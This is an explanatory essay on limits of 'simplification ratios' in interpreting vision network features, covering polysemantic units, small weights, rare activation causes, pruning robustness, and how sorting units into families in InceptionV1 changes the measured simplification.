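Polysemantic units are a bigger problem when one counts connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the one connection is effectively 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Ten such units feeding ten others have 100 kernels between them but 2,500 pairs of meanings, which a ratio based on kernels doesn't count.

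Grouping units into a family can also hide that a unit is polysemantic. In mixed4c, a later layer of InceptionV1, one unit detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads this car feature over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors. Describing those units with a single dog template would leave out their response to cars. Sparse autoencoders can separate such features, but this increases the number of features to explain.

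Simplification ratios also leave out the many small weights. Even in the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues didn't understand the role of many of these. Suppose a mixed3b unit has 5×5 kernels from all 256 units of mixed3a, which makes 6,400 weights. Suppose also that 100 of them have size 0.5, the other 6,300 have size 0.01, and every input is 1. The large weights can contribute at most 50. The small ones can contribute up to 63 if they all have the same sign, but typically only about 0.8 if their signs are random. So we can't tell from the small weights' size alone whether they matter.

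Deleting the small weights is a better way to test whether they matter. In the AlexNet pruning experiments described earlier, 896 features kept a correlation above 0.99 after losing half their kernels, so many weak connections make little difference on ordinary photographs. They might still matter on a few unusual photographs.

### Rare causes and single exceptions

Olah and colleagues grant that their seven arguments don't fully exclude a rare second cause that activates curve detectors. They conclude only that any such cause must be rare or produce weaker responses. A test on randomly chosen images is poor at finding one. If it appears in a share $q$ of images, the chance of missing it in $n$ images is

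$$(1-q)^n$$

A test on 2,000 images has an 82% chance of missing a cause that occurs in one image in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 images.

Even when the test set contains the rare case, an average can hide a failure on it. Suppose a unit's activation is 5 on 100 of 1,000 images and 0 on the rest. The reduced version matches it on every image except one, where it gives 0 instead of 5. The activation error defined earlier is then 5/500, or 1%, although the reduced version fails completely on that image. Overall accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class in the same way.

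Researchers can look for a second cause of the unit's activation by editing weights and predicting the result. The most useful edit is to set every weight that the explanation relies on to zero, then look for pictures that still activate the unit. Any second cause should then be easier to see because the response to curves no longer hides it. An image optimised to activate the unit could mislead, because it can make thousands of small weights act together in a way that photographs never do. A researcher would therefore need to find real pictures that have the same effect.

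Finding an exception in one copy requires a different test, in which a rotated version of another copy replaces it. For example, a researcher can rotate the upward curve detector's incoming kernels by a quarter turn, connect them to the matching rotated units in the previous layer, and use the result in place of the leftward detector. The researcher can then run the original and the replacement on the same pictures and inspect those where they differ most, which would reveal an exception that an average hides. This works cleanly only for quarter turns and reflections, because other rotations don't fit the pixel grid. Bökman and Kahl average a network with its mirror image, which resembles making such a swap for all units at once, but the loss of accuracy they report doesn't identify which copies differ.

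Unusual images can expose both problems. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes generating several images for one unit together, with an extra term in the objective that rewards differences between them. If the unit also responded to another pattern, some of the images should show it. All of them kept the contrast between fine and coarse texture, so the team was reasonably confident there was no second pattern. This is stronger evidence than a set of similar photographs, but the optimisation can still miss a pattern.

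Cassano and colleagues tested whole pruned networks on 17 collections of distorted pictures, including silhouettes and pictures with false colours. Accuracy generally fell as pruning increased, though a ResNet-18 improved on a few collections at some pruning levels. Zhang instead damaged each network by setting a random 10% of its nodes to their average values. Before this damage, the 70%-pruned versions were within a few points of the original network's accuracy. Afterwards, the original kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned versions kept 50% to 55%, and the 90%-pruned versions kept 1% or 2%. The pruned versions may have lost more because parts that look redundant on ordinary pictures act as backups when other parts fail.

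### The choice of families

Researchers have to decide how similar features must be to count as one family. Suppose a layer has twelve units: small curve detectors in four orientations, large curve detectors in the same four orientations, and line detectors at four angles. Researchers could defend at least four ways of sorting these units into families.

| How the researcher sorts the units | Descriptions | Ratio |
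|---|---|---|
| One family of curved and straight contours | 1 | 12 |
| Curves and lines | 2 | 6 |
| Small curves, large curves and lines | 3 | 4 |
| The same three families, with two ill-fitting curve detectors described separately | 5 | 2.4 |

The ratio varies fivefold across the rows, although the network is the same in each. The table omits the added complexity of a broad family's template, which must cover size and curvature as well as angle. The length of the full description includes that complexity, but it still depends on how precisely one describes the units.

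Choices during the analysis can matter as much as the sorting. In Zhang's study, the result depended on the order of the pictures used to search for circuits. Circuits in one 90%-pruned network were 6.1 percentage points larger than the original network's when all pictures of the class came first, and 1.46 points larger when the pictures were shuffled. Zhang chose the 100 classes before extracting any circuits, which at least rules out picking the classes with the best results. Researchers who sort units could similarly choose their membership rule in advance, or report the ratio for several reasonable ways of sorting.

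The ratio also leaves out the work of finding a family, which Olah and colleagues say can be quite a bit. Suppose ten units take an hour each to understand separately, or ten hours in total. If finding the family takes five hours, understanding one member takes one, and checking each of the other nine takes 15 minutes, the total is 8.25 hours. The tenfold simplification then saves less than a fifth of the time. However, the search happens only once, and everyone who later studies the same network can use the result. Families that recur in other networks save time there too.

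### From early vision to the whole network

Olah and colleagues think the vast majority of features in early vision come in versions that differ by rotation, hue, scale or some combination. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs more common. A family of ten rotated copies can give a simplification ratio of 10, but a mirrored pair can give at most 2.

This limits what an early-vision ratio implies for InceptionV1 as a whole. Going by the layer sizes that Szegedy and colleagues published, the seven later modules have 4,752 units, compared with 1,056 in the first five layers. Suppose every early unit belonged to a family of ten, which is far more than anyone has shown. If the later units had no copies at all, the ratio for all 5,808 units would be

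$$\frac{5{,}808}{105.6+4{,}752}\approx1.2$$

If every later unit had a mirrored twin, the ratio would still be only 2.3.

Olah and colleagues hoped for a further "order of magnitude" simplification only in early vision, where building symmetry into future networks might take understanding from "possible with effort" to "easily achievable". They had not measured a tenfold reduction in any network. The mirror-symmetric networks of Bökman and colleagues come closest to testing this at ordinary accuracy, but they only halve the number of weights, and it is unknown whether their units are easier to understand.

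Later layers contain other kinds of repetition. For example, one unit in InceptionV1 detects a person on one side of the picture and an animal on the other, and a second unit detects the mirrored arrangement. Person detectors excite each unit on the side where the person should be and inhibit it on the other, while dog detectors mostly do the reverse. Someone who understands one unit can work out the other by flipping the kernels.

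More abstract patterns also recur. Olah and colleagues describe one they call "unioning over cases", in which the network detects several versions of a thing separately and then combines them, as it does with left-facing and right-facing dog heads. They suggest that such patterns may eventually matter more than individual circuits. But someone who recognises unioning over cases in a new circuit still has to work out which cases the network is combining.
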